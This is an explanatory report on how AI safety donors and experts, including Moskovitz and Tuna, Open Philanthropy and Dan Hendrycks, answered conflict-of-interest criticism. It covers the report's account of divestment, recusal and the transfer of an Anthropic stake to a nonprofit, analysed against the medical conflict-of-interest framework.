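# How AI safety funders and experts responded to conflict-of-interest criticism

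## What the critics alleged and what counts as a conflict of interest

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including catastrophes on the scale of a pandemic or a war. For years a handful of wealthy donors paid for much of it. Many of them came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and careers do the most good. From 2023 on, as governments began to write rules for AI, journalists, ethics experts and political opponents pointed out that some of the people warning about the technology had invested in the companies building it, sat on those companies' boards or married into their leadership. The critics called this a conflict of interest. The donors and experts at first responded only with statements. Later, some gave up shares, some left posts, and the largest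 funder changed its grants and its name. They gave reasons unrelated to the criticism for several of these changes.

### The donors and the two companies

Most of the money originally comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then Asana, a software company, and Tuna was a Wall Street Journal reporter before she took up philanthropy. In 2011 they set up a foundation, Good Ventures, intending to give away the vast majority of their wealth. In *Our Story*, they say it has given more than $5 billion so far to causes including malaria, lead poisoning, pandemics and AI.

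Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a Stanford PACS interview with Tuna. A separate organisation, Open Philanthropy, researched and recommended its grants. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It announced its present name, Coefficient Giving, in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Tuna chairs the organisation, and its communications director wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* that for most of its history it had worked primarily as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures".

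Holden Karnofsky was at GiveWell when he met the couple and impressed them by explaining how cheaply iodised salt prevents intellectual disability. He later became executive director of Open Philanthropy.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to it of $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's public write-up, *OpenAI General Support* (2017), justified the grant more by the partnership it would create than by the money OpenAI would receive. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other board member, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit roughly once a week. The write-up also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's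 sister Daniela. Karnofsky and Daniela later married.

The Amodei siblings then left OpenAI and, with several colleagues, founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He became chief executive and she became president. In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz also invested, but the company did not say how much. He was also a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reported that Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The Times expected Moskovitz's early investment to be worth billions.

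The 2017 grant, which people often confuse with the 2021 investment, was charitable money paid to a nonprofit and came with a board seat but no shares. The 2021 investment gave Moskovitz part ownership of a company.

### What a conflict of interest is

The most developed account of conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where drug companies pay many of the doctors and researchers who judge their products. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (2009) defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgment about a primary one. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine wrote this definition, drawing on work by the political theorist Dennis Thompson.

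A person's primary interest is the duty that others rely on them to carry out. For a doctor it is the patient's welfare, and for someone who recommends charitable grants or advises a senator on AI it is something vaguer, like the public good. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to family or friends. Nearly all are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the duty. A conflict of interest is the risk that a secondary interest will influence a decision, so it exists even if no decision is ever changed.

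The secondary interests involved were financial, personal and institutional. A financial interest is an individual's stake in the outcome, such as shares, a salary or a spouse's equity. A personal interest is loyalty to a relative, a friend or a housemate. Karnofsky had both because his wife co-founded a company. An institutional interest belongs to an organisation. For example, a foundation has one if its endowment grows when an AI company's shares rise, even if none of its staff gains financially.

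The committee thought it was beside the point for people accused of a conflict to say, as they often do, that they would never let money influence them. Outsiders cannot read motives, and an inquiry thorough enough to establish them would be slow and intrusive. The committee also saw little help in asking critics to judge the decision and ignore the finances, because most people affected by a professional's decision cannot judge it, and those who can may do so only after the damage. This reasoning applies more strongly to AI policy than to medicine, because a drug trial can be repeated, but nobody can rerun history to see whether a licensing rule prevented a disaster.

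An appearance of conflict exists when a situation would make a reasonable outsider suspicious, whether or not it affects anyone's judgment. The committee disliked policies that set "perceived" conflicts against "actual" ones, because the contrast suggests that a conflict becomes real only once someone has put the secondary interest first. By then the problem is misconduct, which calls for other procedures. The committee also feared that a loose notion of appearance would let "uninformed people or predisposed reporters" cast suspicion on proper conduct. Still, it named public confidence as one of the two purposes of any conflict-of-interest policy, along with the integrity of the judgment itself, so it could hardly dismiss what outsiders think. It wanted suspicion to be based on experience and accessible facts. Suspicion of a man who owns part of Anthropic and pays for work on AI regulation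 easily meets that standard. The case is much less clear for a young fellow in a Senate office whose salary comes from a charity funded by a foundation whose founder owns the shares.

Conflicts also vary in severity. The committee considered how likely undue influence is and how serious the resulting harm could be. The likelihood depends on the value of the interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the decision-maker has. The seriousness depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether the decision-maker is accountable to anyone. Tuna told her Stanford interviewer that philanthropists face fewer constraints than governments, which must justify themselves to voters, or businesses, which must justify themselves to shareholders. She considered this a strength because it lets a foundation back unproven research for decades. By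 the committee's criteria, the same weaker accountability makes any conflict a foundation has more severe.

### Politico's investigation

In the autumn of 2023, the US Senate was holding listening sessions on AI with technology executives, and Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was preparing legislation. That October, Politico published an investigation of who was advising Congress, which Lazzaro (2023) summarised for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The best-known channel for this funding was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains technology fellows and places them in government.

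Each of Schumer's three lieutenants on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, had an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently unveiled a plan to license AI development. His fellow had come to Congress straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense and State, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. Politico reported these placements alongside the investment, the board seat and the marriage that linked the funder to OpenAI and Anthropic.

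None of it broke the law. Lazzaro pointed to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits cover the salaries of such fellows. The critics' objections were about ethics and influence, and they varied. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, complained of a push to make lawmakers care only about long-term risk, and asked what evidence supported it. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the dominant firms because only some companies could cope with it. The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, a strongly partisan right-wing account, brought her argument to a different readership.

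Lazzaro also noted that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, and that other industries behave in much the same way. That makes the fellows look less exceptional. But unlike company lobbyists, whose clients are known, the fellows work as members of a senator's staff.

### Five charges

The criticism from 2023 onwards mixes together five charges. They rest on different facts and call for different remedies.

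Critics who alleged a financial interest argued that backers of AI regulation would profit from it. By Raji's argument, a licence requirement keeps challengers out, which makes a share in an established company more valuable. But Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, argued that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and leave start-ups with weaker systems alone. A licence could have both effects, costing Anthropic money this year and protecting it next year from a rival that grows large enough to need one. Which effect is bigger depends on the threshold for needing a licence and how much of the cost is fixed, and nobody could have known this in 2023 because Congress had not written the rule. Levine's argument therefore weakens the claim that Moskovitz was backing regulation to get richer, but Moskovitz still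 owned part of a company whose value the regulation could affect.

Personal ties are the best documented of the five, because Open Philanthropy disclosed them in writing. Its executive director recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, where his housemate and future brother-in-law worked, and took a seat on OpenAI's board. The disclosure does not show that anyone favoured a relative. Open Philanthropy gave substantial reasons for the grant. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two organisations best placed to shape how advanced AI would develop, and it wanted influence at OpenAI early. But it also said that existing informal relationships between the two staffs would help communication, and critics later objected to those relationships.

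Criticism of a funder's policy agenda is more about its beliefs than about financial gain. A week after Politico's story, Matsakis (2023) reported in Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harms from future AI models. Rethink Priorities, a think tank with links to effective altruism, had received $2.7 million of that money to study AI governance and was funding the new Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The Center for AI Safety, another grantee, had just registered its first lobbyist. Matsakis thought lawmakers needed to hear from people outside this circle. Her reporting also shows that the circle had more than one donor. The founder of Americans for Responsible Innovation said he was paying for it himself, and the AI Policy Institute had started with anonymous money from technology and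 finance.

Strictly speaking, an agenda is not a conflict of interest. The Institute of Medicine committee distinguished conflicts between a duty and a private interest from conflicts between two aims that could each be considered the duty. A foundation that thinks AI might kill millions of people, and pays others to say so, is pursuing its primary interest as it understands it. Critics who say this crowds out work on discrimination, surveillance or jobs are objecting to the power of money in politics. That objection can be valid, but selling shares would not address it.

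Lazzaro alleged concealment, writing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. The evidence for this is mixed. Open Philanthropy had disclosed the engagement, the shared house and the board seat on its OpenAI grant page six years before Politico's story, and Anthropic had named Moskovitz as an investor in its own announcement. But Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such relationship disclosures as a general practice in August 2017, five months after that page appeared. Publishing a fact on a foundation's website also doesn't mean that a senator's constituents, or the people who meet with the senator's adviser, know it.

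The last criticism is that researchers depend on one funder. A researcher who may never find another large donor has reason not to offend this one, even if the donor never gives an instruction. Open Philanthropy saw this problem early. When it explained its grant to OpenAI, it said that it often hesitated to provide too high a proportion of any organisation's budget, and that OpenAI had plenty of other money, which was less true of its other grantees in AI risk. Some critics thought the funders were too gentle with the companies. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued in 2023 that effective altruist institutions would not pay for public campaigns for a pause because they wanted to keep their influence inside the companies. Her complaint is nearly the opposite of the accusation that the donors were scaring Congress into action, though both hold that the money shapes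 what people say.

By September 2026 critics were linking the charges together. The writer Kevin Bass claimed in a post on X that Moskovitz's Anthropic equity helped to fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, that these two supported METR, an outside organisation that tests Anthropic's models, and that the same money paid for alarming journalism that lifted Anthropic's value. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported that it had nearly 5 million views and that Protos had not checked whether the post's claims were true. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models for testing. Moskovitz's ownership of the equity is agreed, but the claim that anyone paid for alarming articles to raise Anthropic's value is an inference about motive.

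### The first replies

The funders first responded with statements. Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, called talk of pecuniary motives "misguided", and Moskovitz pledged that his returns from Anthropic would go to philanthropy. Levine also said that Open Philanthropy and Horizon were separate. He said Horizon's founders had worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy when they started the fellowship, but only until they could set up a legal entity and pay fellows directly, and that Open Philanthropy had no say in screening, training or placing fellows.

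The spokesman's reply that the suspicion was misguided addressed motives, and the Institute of Medicine's committee had already found that kind of reply inadequate. The reply may well have been true, but readers in 2023 had only the spokesman's word for it. Moskovitz and Tuna had been giving their fortune away for over a decade before Politico wrote about them. In 2026, in the week of a stock market listing, the Times reported that Moskovitz was publicly worried that Anthropic was moving too fast, which someone seeking profit would be unlikely to say at that time.

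The pledge mattered more because it concerned what would happen to the money. It changed little in practice, since Moskovitz and Tuna already meant to give away nearly everything, but for the same reason they stood to gain little personally from Anthropic in the first place. They still had a real institutional interest, because they would have more to spend on the causes they cared about if Anthropic prospered. The pledge was also only a promise, as Moskovitz still owned the shares and could change his mind. After he moved the stake into a nonprofit in 2025, he could deny personal gain more strongly, and in 2026 he told critics that there was "no personal benefit".

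Statements could do little to resolve the other four charges, each of which needs a different kind of action. Divestment means selling or giving up an asset so that its owner no longer gains from its value. Recusal means staying out of a particular decision while keeping the interest that creates the conflict.

| Charge | Kind of step that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Financial interest | Divestment. Moving the asset to a charity ends the private gain but leaves an institutional interest |
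| Personal ties | Recusal from decisions about the relative's company, or leaving the post |
| A funder's policy agenda | Narrowing what the funder pays for, or giving fellows and grantees real independence from it |
| Concealment | Disclosure of funders, shareholdings and relationships |
| Dependence on one funder | More donors, and limits on whose money an organisation accepts |

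## Giving up shares: Dan Hendrycks and the California AI bill

Divestment is the most direct response to an accusation of financial conflict of interest. How much it achieves depends on whether the owner gave up the whole stake, who holds it now, when it changed hands and at what price. An advocate who sells after a year of lobbying has no financial interest in what happens next, but the sale price may already include any value the lobbying added.

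People often confuse divestment with weaker or different arrangements. Someone who never accepts equity has nothing to divest, and shares could not have influenced their past advice. A pledge, like Moskovitz's about his Anthropic returns, is only a promise. Recusal suits an official who awards contracts, because someone else can award any that pose a conflict, but it suits an advocate badly, who cannot step aside from a bill without giving up the work of persuading legislators to pass it.

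Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, was in roughly that position in July 2024. He founded and runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns AI could cause human extinction.

### The bill and the start-up

SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and hire outside auditors. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), its three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety), the progressive group Economic Security California Action, and the youth movement Encode Justice. The fund's senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, said the center created it partly because Wiener and other policymakers kept asking for help that a charity of its kind could not give. He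 said the fund offered technical advice and Wiener's office made the final decisions. Hendrycks defended the bill online and testified for it before the Judiciary Committee on 2 July.

Opponents were already attacking the funding behind the bill. In mid-July Fortune (2024) noted that Open Philanthropy funded the center, and that Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, had mocked a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism. Neither point concerned anyone's shares, but Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that builds security products for AI developers. Gray Swan had operated out of public view until it announced its launch on 16 July.

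Gorrell (2024) made the charge within days in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, an article for the technology site Pirate Wires. He argued that Hendrycks could profit from a market he had helped to create, because his lobbying arm had in effect written a bill that would force companies to prove their models were safe, and his company, Gray Swan, sold what they would need to prove it. Gorrell added that Hendrycks might gain "outsized power over the AI sector" if Gray Swan's tools became regulators' standard for judging safety.

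The newsletter copy of this article is dated 19 June 2024, but the web copy is dated 19 July (Pirate Wires, 2024). Only the July date fits, because Gorrell mentions the 2 July testimony and says the launch was on "Tuesday", which matches 16 July, three days before the web date. The June date would mean that Hendrycks waited five weeks before acting on the accusation.

Hendrycks was answering critics on X by 17 July, before the Pirate Wires article appeared. He wrote that the bill's audits, like those of an accounting firm, would check whether a company had done what it said, not whether its testing was good enough. He also wrote that Gray Swan had no intention or plan to offer such audits. Pirate Wires called these replies "unclear at best", pointing out that an intention can change and that Gray Swan's website listed him as co-founder and chief strategy advisor, while he described himself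 only as an advisor.

On 25 July, nine days after its launch, Gray Swan (2024) stated that it took no position on SB 1047, that it was not and would not become a compliance auditing company, and that it would not design products to satisfy the bill's audit requirements. It also announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity.

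### Whether Gray Swan stood to gain

The accusation depends on what the bill would have made companies buy, and from whom. The bill applied only to "covered models", which until 2027 meant mainly models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The Assembly committee's analysts wrote in June that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of that much computing. So in 2024 the bill would have created no known customers for Gray Swan, and the likely future customers were a few very rich companies that already employed safety researchers.

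Those companies would have needed an outside auditor. In the version the Assembly committee considered in June, this requirement began in 2028, and a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited the auditors. Pirate Wires first reported that the division would designate the auditors and later corrected this; the mistake may have come from the June version. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both houses at the end of August, required annual audits from January 2026. The auditor would have had to assess the developer's steps to comply, examine its internal controls and list any breaches.

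That mostly supports Hendrycks's comparison with an accounting firm. But one of the duties was to take reasonable care in assessing a model's dangers, and an auditor could hardly check that without judging whether the tests were any good.

Gorrell's better argument was that even if an accounting firm did the audits, it would have to work from test results, which a tool like Shade, one of Gray Swan's first two products, could produce. The final bill partly supports this. It required developers to assess, before releasing a covered model, whether it could cause mass casualties or comparable damage, and to record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. If the state sued, the quality and rigour of that work would help determine whether the developer had taken reasonable care, as would a comparison with rival developers' safety protocols. The fine for a first violation that caused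 harm could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or $10 million if the computing cost $100 million.

The bill did not require developers to buy testing from outside firms, but a company with that exposure has a reason to buy the best testing it can find. Gray Swan had also just won a UK government contract worth about £129,000 for work that included measuring offensive cyber capability, and the harms the bill covered included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. However, the committee's analysts thought the required assessments broadly matched what the big developers already claimed to do. If so, much of the demand for testing would have existed without the bill.

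Gray Swan could have gained from the bill, though probably indirectly and not by much in the early years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so there is no way to check. But by the standard the National Academies set for medicine, a conflict of interest does not depend on the size of the eventual gain. When Hendrycks testified, he owned part of Gray Swan and was asking legislators to rely on his judgment about a bill that affected its market. Gorrell did not report whether Hendrycks had told them about his stake. The charge overstated how directly the company would profit, but giving up the shares was still the right response.

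### The $20 million figure and the equity he turned down

After the veto, the blogger Scott Alexander, a supporter of the bill, wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Hendrycks had given up AI company shares worth about $20 million because "trolls" were using them to discredit him as a lobbyist. Readers questioned this, and Alexander added a footnote saying that the Gray Swan stake was worth nowhere near that amount and that the $20 million was equity in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Hendrycks says he turned that equity down.

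The figure is therefore Alexander's report of Hendrycks's own account, and it refers to shares that Hendrycks turned down. He never held xAI shares, so he did not divest from the company. He became its safety adviser in 2023, when Musk founded it, and TIME reported that he took no equity and a salary of $1 a year to avoid conflicts of interest. If he refused the shares when he joined, he did so a year before the 2024 criticism, and Alexander's first version wrongly credited the critics with his decision.

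The refusal is in some ways the more impressive of the two, because he gave up more money, if the figure is right, and nobody had yet accused him of anything. It also makes his stake in Gray Swan harder to explain. He had evidently considered how equity in an AI company would affect his credibility, and then held some in a start-up while he campaigned for a bill on AI safety testing. Perhaps he saw a small security company as part of the same mission and no threat to his independence. That would be a reasonable view for a founder, but legislators had no way of knowing he held it.

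In November 2024 Hendrycks became an adviser to Scale AI on terms similar to those he had at xAI. Scale AI labels data for training AI models and was then worth about $14 billion. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, quoted him as saying that he held no equity in any of his advisory roles and that Scale AI paid him more than xAI did, "namely $12 a year instead of $1".

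### Ian Hogarth's terms in the UK

A British official had divested more thoroughly a year before Hendrycks did. In June 2023 the UK government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair its Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute and later the AI Security Institute. When it announced the appointment, the government said he had agreed to divest personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT) or tools for making them safe.

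The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was slow to publish the details of its measures for Ian Hogarth's holdings. In October 2023, four months after he started, its top civil servant, Sarah Munby (2023), told a House of Lords committee that she was still "putting in place" measures for each holding. She said that she and Hogarth had signed a statement setting out the measures, but that it was commercially sensitive and would stay private. DSIT did not publish *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024) until October 2024.

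DSIT identified four investments that fell within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth gave up his shares in the first three and in Faculty, even though DSIT had judged Faculty out of scope. He kept his Stability AI shares under an arrangement that prevented him from personally gaining from them. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions about companies in which he had an interest, and not to share inside information from the job.

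Hogarth sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he took the post, regardless of what they were worth on the day of the sale. If a stake was worth £1 million when he started and £3 million when he sold it, he would have received £1 million and given up the £2 million it gained while he was shaping government policy on AI. Anthropic's value has since risen enormously, so this may have cost him a lot, but DSIT did not publish the sums or name the buyers. The UK government also published the terms for a second adviser, which were looser because they let the department's top official decide whether the adviser could keep any gain made after the appointment began.

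Even so, Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural, an investment firm, and promised to recuse himself from its decisions about companies directly within the institute's scope. Dismantling the firm's portfolio was impractical, so DSIT used recusal for Plural's investments and divestment for Hogarth's own shares.

Gray Swan published far less. It did not say whether Hendrycks sold his stake or gave it away, who received it, at what price or by what date. He was a private citizen who answered to no department, and shares in a company launched nine days earlier may have been hard to value. But the public has only the company's word for the transaction and cannot tell whether he made money on it.

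### What critics said, and what he kept

Alexander presented the divestment as proof of character, and wrote that Hendrycks had a reputation for being incorruptible. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten countered that Hendrycks had divested only after being caught, and another objected to the word "trolls" because the critics might have been pointing out a real conflict. These are anonymous comments under a single blog post, so they are weak evidence of wider opinion, but the sequence of events does support the complaint about timing.

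Supporters of SB 1047 thought critics scrutinized only their side's financial interests. Opponents in Congress cited an article against the bill by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. Alexander quoted a complaint that Li had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that campaigned loudly against the bill. Her article did not mention the start-up. Newsom named her to his new board of advisers on AI on the day of the veto. Her stake does not excuse Hendrycks's, but few people on either side of the argument were free of financial interests.

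There is little sign that the accusation or the divestment affected the outcome. The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9 about a month after Hendrycks gave up his shares, and Newsom wrote in his veto letter that he rejected it because it covered only the largest models. Opponents also continued to suspect financial motives unrelated to Hendrycks's shares in Gray Swan, calling the bill a plot by the big AI companies to shut out competitors even though OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Alexander thought their opposition proved the theory wrong. Another commenter pointed out that those companies might not have been worried about start-ups and might have seen only the cost.

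After giving up his shares, Hendrycks still had colleagues at Gray Swan whose success he presumably wanted, and the company still had his expertise. Unpaid work can also benefit both sides. Goldman suggested that Scale AI was getting an adviser with connections throughout the industry, who was close to Musk and might strengthen its ties to the incoming Trump administration. Hendrycks gained access and influence, which is close to what Gorrell had meant by power over the sector, and taking a one-dollar salary did not remove that benefit.

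Divestment also did not change the center's policy aims or its dependence on donors who shared them. Pirate Wires put Open Philanthropy's grants to the center at about $10 million. Selling shares could not satisfy a critic who thought this money had too much influence in Sacramento. Divestment is also an option only for people who own the asset themselves, and Holden Karnofsky's exposure to Anthropic came through his wife's equity.

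Hendrycks continued to combine nonprofit and industry roles. In April 2025, when he contributed to an AI conference in Singapore, SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025) described him as executive director of the Center for AI Safety, where he led research and policy work, and as safety adviser to xAI, with a symbolic $1 salary and no equity.

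## Moving the Moskovitz and Tuna stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit

In early 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna donated their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit. They had owned part of the company for almost four years. The shares have risen several times over in value since the donation.

Forbes reported the transfer in a November 2025 profile of Tuna and estimated the stake at $500 million. Tuna said the couple wanted any "significant financial return" to go back into philanthropy and wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Some later accounts date the transfer to November 2025, but that is the date of the profile. Forbes also reported that neither the couple nor their foundation owned any part of OpenAI.

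It is unclear how much the criticism prompted the transfer, which came more than a year after Politico's investigation. Tuna's first reason would have applied without the criticism, since the couple already planned to give away nearly everything. They also don't seem to have hurried to disclose the transfer. For most of 2025, a critic who wrote that Moskovitz would profit personally from Anthropic would have been wrong and unable to find out. Announcing the transfer when it happened would have dispelled that perception sooner.

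### Which nonprofit, and who controls it

Neither Forbes nor the couple's spokesperson named the nonprofit, which Forbes called a "non-profit vehicle". In November 2026 the spokesperson told the New York Times that the couple had transferred the stake to avoid personally profiting. The Associated Press reported this and described the recipient as "undisclosed". Forbes and the spokesperson both referred to the couple's stake as a whole, which suggests that they kept no shares, but neither confirmed this.

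The obvious candidate for the nonprofit is the Good Ventures Foundation. In the viral post about METR, Bass (2026) alleged that the foundation holds the shares and that they make up most of its portfolio. The foundation's published accounts do not confirm or refute this, because the latest figures in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* are for 2024, the year before the transfer, when the foundation had $7.94 billion in assets.

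The couple could also have used a donor-advised fund, an account whose holder recommends grants while a sponsoring charity legally owns the assets. Forbes reported that they already keep some of their charitable money in such funds. Or they could have used one of the tax-exempt nonprofits affiliated with Coefficient Giving, which is itself a limited liability company, according to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free*.

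With any of these, the couple would probably keep a large say over the money. Good Ventures is their own foundation, Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving, and sponsors of donor-advised funds normally follow the holder's recommendations. The couple might instead have given the shares to a charity they have no influence over, but they would then have had good reason to say so, because it would have removed a conflict.

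The type of nonprofit affects how much outsiders can check. A private foundation must list the property it sold on its annual tax return, the IRS's *Form 990-PF* (2025), along with the dates, the price and whether it bought the property or received it as a gift. If Good Ventures holds the Anthropic shares and sells them, the public will eventually be able to see when and for how much. A donor-advised fund would reveal much less, because public filings name the sponsor and not the account holder.

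The nonprofit probably sold no shares in Anthropic's stock market listing. Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* reported that existing shareholders sold 23,648,646 shares in the offering. Before the listing, Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу* reported that each of the seven co-founders planned to sell just over 3.3 million shares, worth about $250 million at $74 each. At that price, $250 million worth of stock is 3,378,378 shares, and seven times that is 23,648,646, so the founders' planned sales account for the entire total. The nonprofit could still have sold shares privately before the listing or on the open market afterwards.

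### Five ways to handle the shares

The couple had other options for the stake. These differ in who profits if Anthropic does well, whether a charity's budget depends on the company, and who votes the shares.

| What the owner does | Private gain | Institutional interest | Voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the shares and pledges the proceeds | Remains until the owner pays | Present if a charity is counting on the money | Stays with the owner |
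| Donates the shares | Ends, apart from any tax saving | The charity gains and loses with the share price | Goes to the charity, which the donor may run |
| Sells the shares and donates the cash | Ends, apart from any tax saving | Ends | Goes to the buyer |
| Puts the shares in a blind trust | Remains | None, unless the owner has promised the money to a charity | Goes to the trustee |
| Hands control to independent people | Depends on who still owns the shares | Remains if a charity owns them | Goes to the new controllers |

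Until 2025, Moskovitz kept his shares and pledged to give away the returns. Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, still take this approach (Fortune, 2026). A donor cannot take back shares given to a charity, so the transfer was a real improvement on the 2023 promise.

Donors can still save tax by giving shares away. Elon Musk announced that he would give every child in the US a share of SpaceX. In Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026), Ray Madoff, a law professor at Boston College, estimated that giving away roughly $10 billion of stock through a charity could save Musk about $7 billion in tax. Musk's position may differ a lot from Moskovitz's, and the size of any tax saving on the Anthropic shares is not public. But "no personal benefit", the phrase Moskovitz used in 2026, is strictly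 true only if giving the shares away saved him no tax. Even a large saving would not grow with Anthropic's later success, so it gives him little reason to favour the company now.

Selling the shares and donating the cash is the only option in the table that ends both the private gain and the institutional interest, but selling early can mean giving up large gains. The bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic, and its stake sold for $884 million in 2024, which helped to repay customers, according to Fortune (2025). FTX needed the cash, but a foundation with billions in other assets did not. If Moskovitz and Tuna had sold at $500 million in early 2025, they would have given up several billion dollars that could go to fighting malaria or lead poisoning. This is the best argument for keeping the shares, but it gets stronger as the conflict gets worse, because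 the more the shares might rise, the greater both the conflict and the loss from selling.

The stake was also harder to sell in early 2025 than it is now, because Anthropic was private and its shares did not trade on an exchange. The Associated Press reported that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If similar limits apply to the nonprofit, it could start selling then, and keeping the shares after that would be its own choice.

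In a blind trust, an independent trustee manages someone's assets without telling them about purchases or sales. It works best for a politician with a broad portfolio, who after a year or two no longer knows what they own. It would have done little for Moskovitz, because he would know he had put in his Anthropic stake. Unless the trustee sold it, he would have as much reason as before to want the company to prosper.

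The couple could have donated the shares to a charity and let independent trustees decide when to sell, how to vote and perhaps which AI groups receive the money. The charity's budget would still rise with Anthropic's shares, but the people who gain a bigger budget would not be the ones choosing which evaluators and advocates to fund. Critics now object most to the same people being in both positions.

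Voting power matters least here. According to Astera, the co-founders were due to hold 51.1% of the votes after the listing, so no outside shareholder could outvote them. Moskovitz and Tuna's stake is probably less than 1% of the company. Moskovitz had better access as a board observer.

### How the stake grew

Forbes's $500 million is the only published estimate of the stake's value with a clear origin, but it could be the value either in early 2025, when the couple moved the stake, or in November 2025, when Forbes wrote about it. Anthropic's valuation tripled in between, from $61.5 billion in March to $183 billion in September.

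The couple owned about 0.27% of Anthropic if their stake was worth $500 million at the September valuation, or about 0.81% if it was worth that much in March. Multiplying each percentage by Anthropic's later value gives an estimate of what the stake became worth. In May 2026 the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic 2026). Its shares began trading on 19 November after being offered at $83 each, and the Associated Press put the company's value at $1.5 trillion.

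By 3 December the share price had reached a record $122.18 and the company was worth roughly $1.63 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. That number covers only existing shares, so it isn't comparable with the $1.5 trillion, which appears also to include stock promised to employees. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) distinguished the two counts, valuing the company on its first day of trading at about $2 trillion by the wider count and at most $1.5 trillion by the narrower one. By the wider count, a price of $122.18 makes Anthropic worth about $2.2 trillion.

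| Date | Anthropic's value | Stake, if worth $500 million in September 2025 | Stake, if worth $500 million in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $2.6 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Listing price, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $4.1 billion | $12.2 billion |
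| 3 December 2026 | about $2.2 trillion | $6.0 billion | $18.0 billion |

These figures assume that the nonprofit sold nothing, and they ignore dilution, which shrinks each existing share's portion of the company when new shares are issued. The investors who put in $65 billion in May 2026 received about 6.7% of the company. In November, Anthropic sold roughly another 8% for nearly $118 billion through the offering and a private sale to other companies. Together these sales cut an older stake by about 14%, which lowers $6.0 billion to about $5.2 billion and $18.0 billion to about $15.4 billion. Other fundraising and share grants to staff would lower both numbers further.

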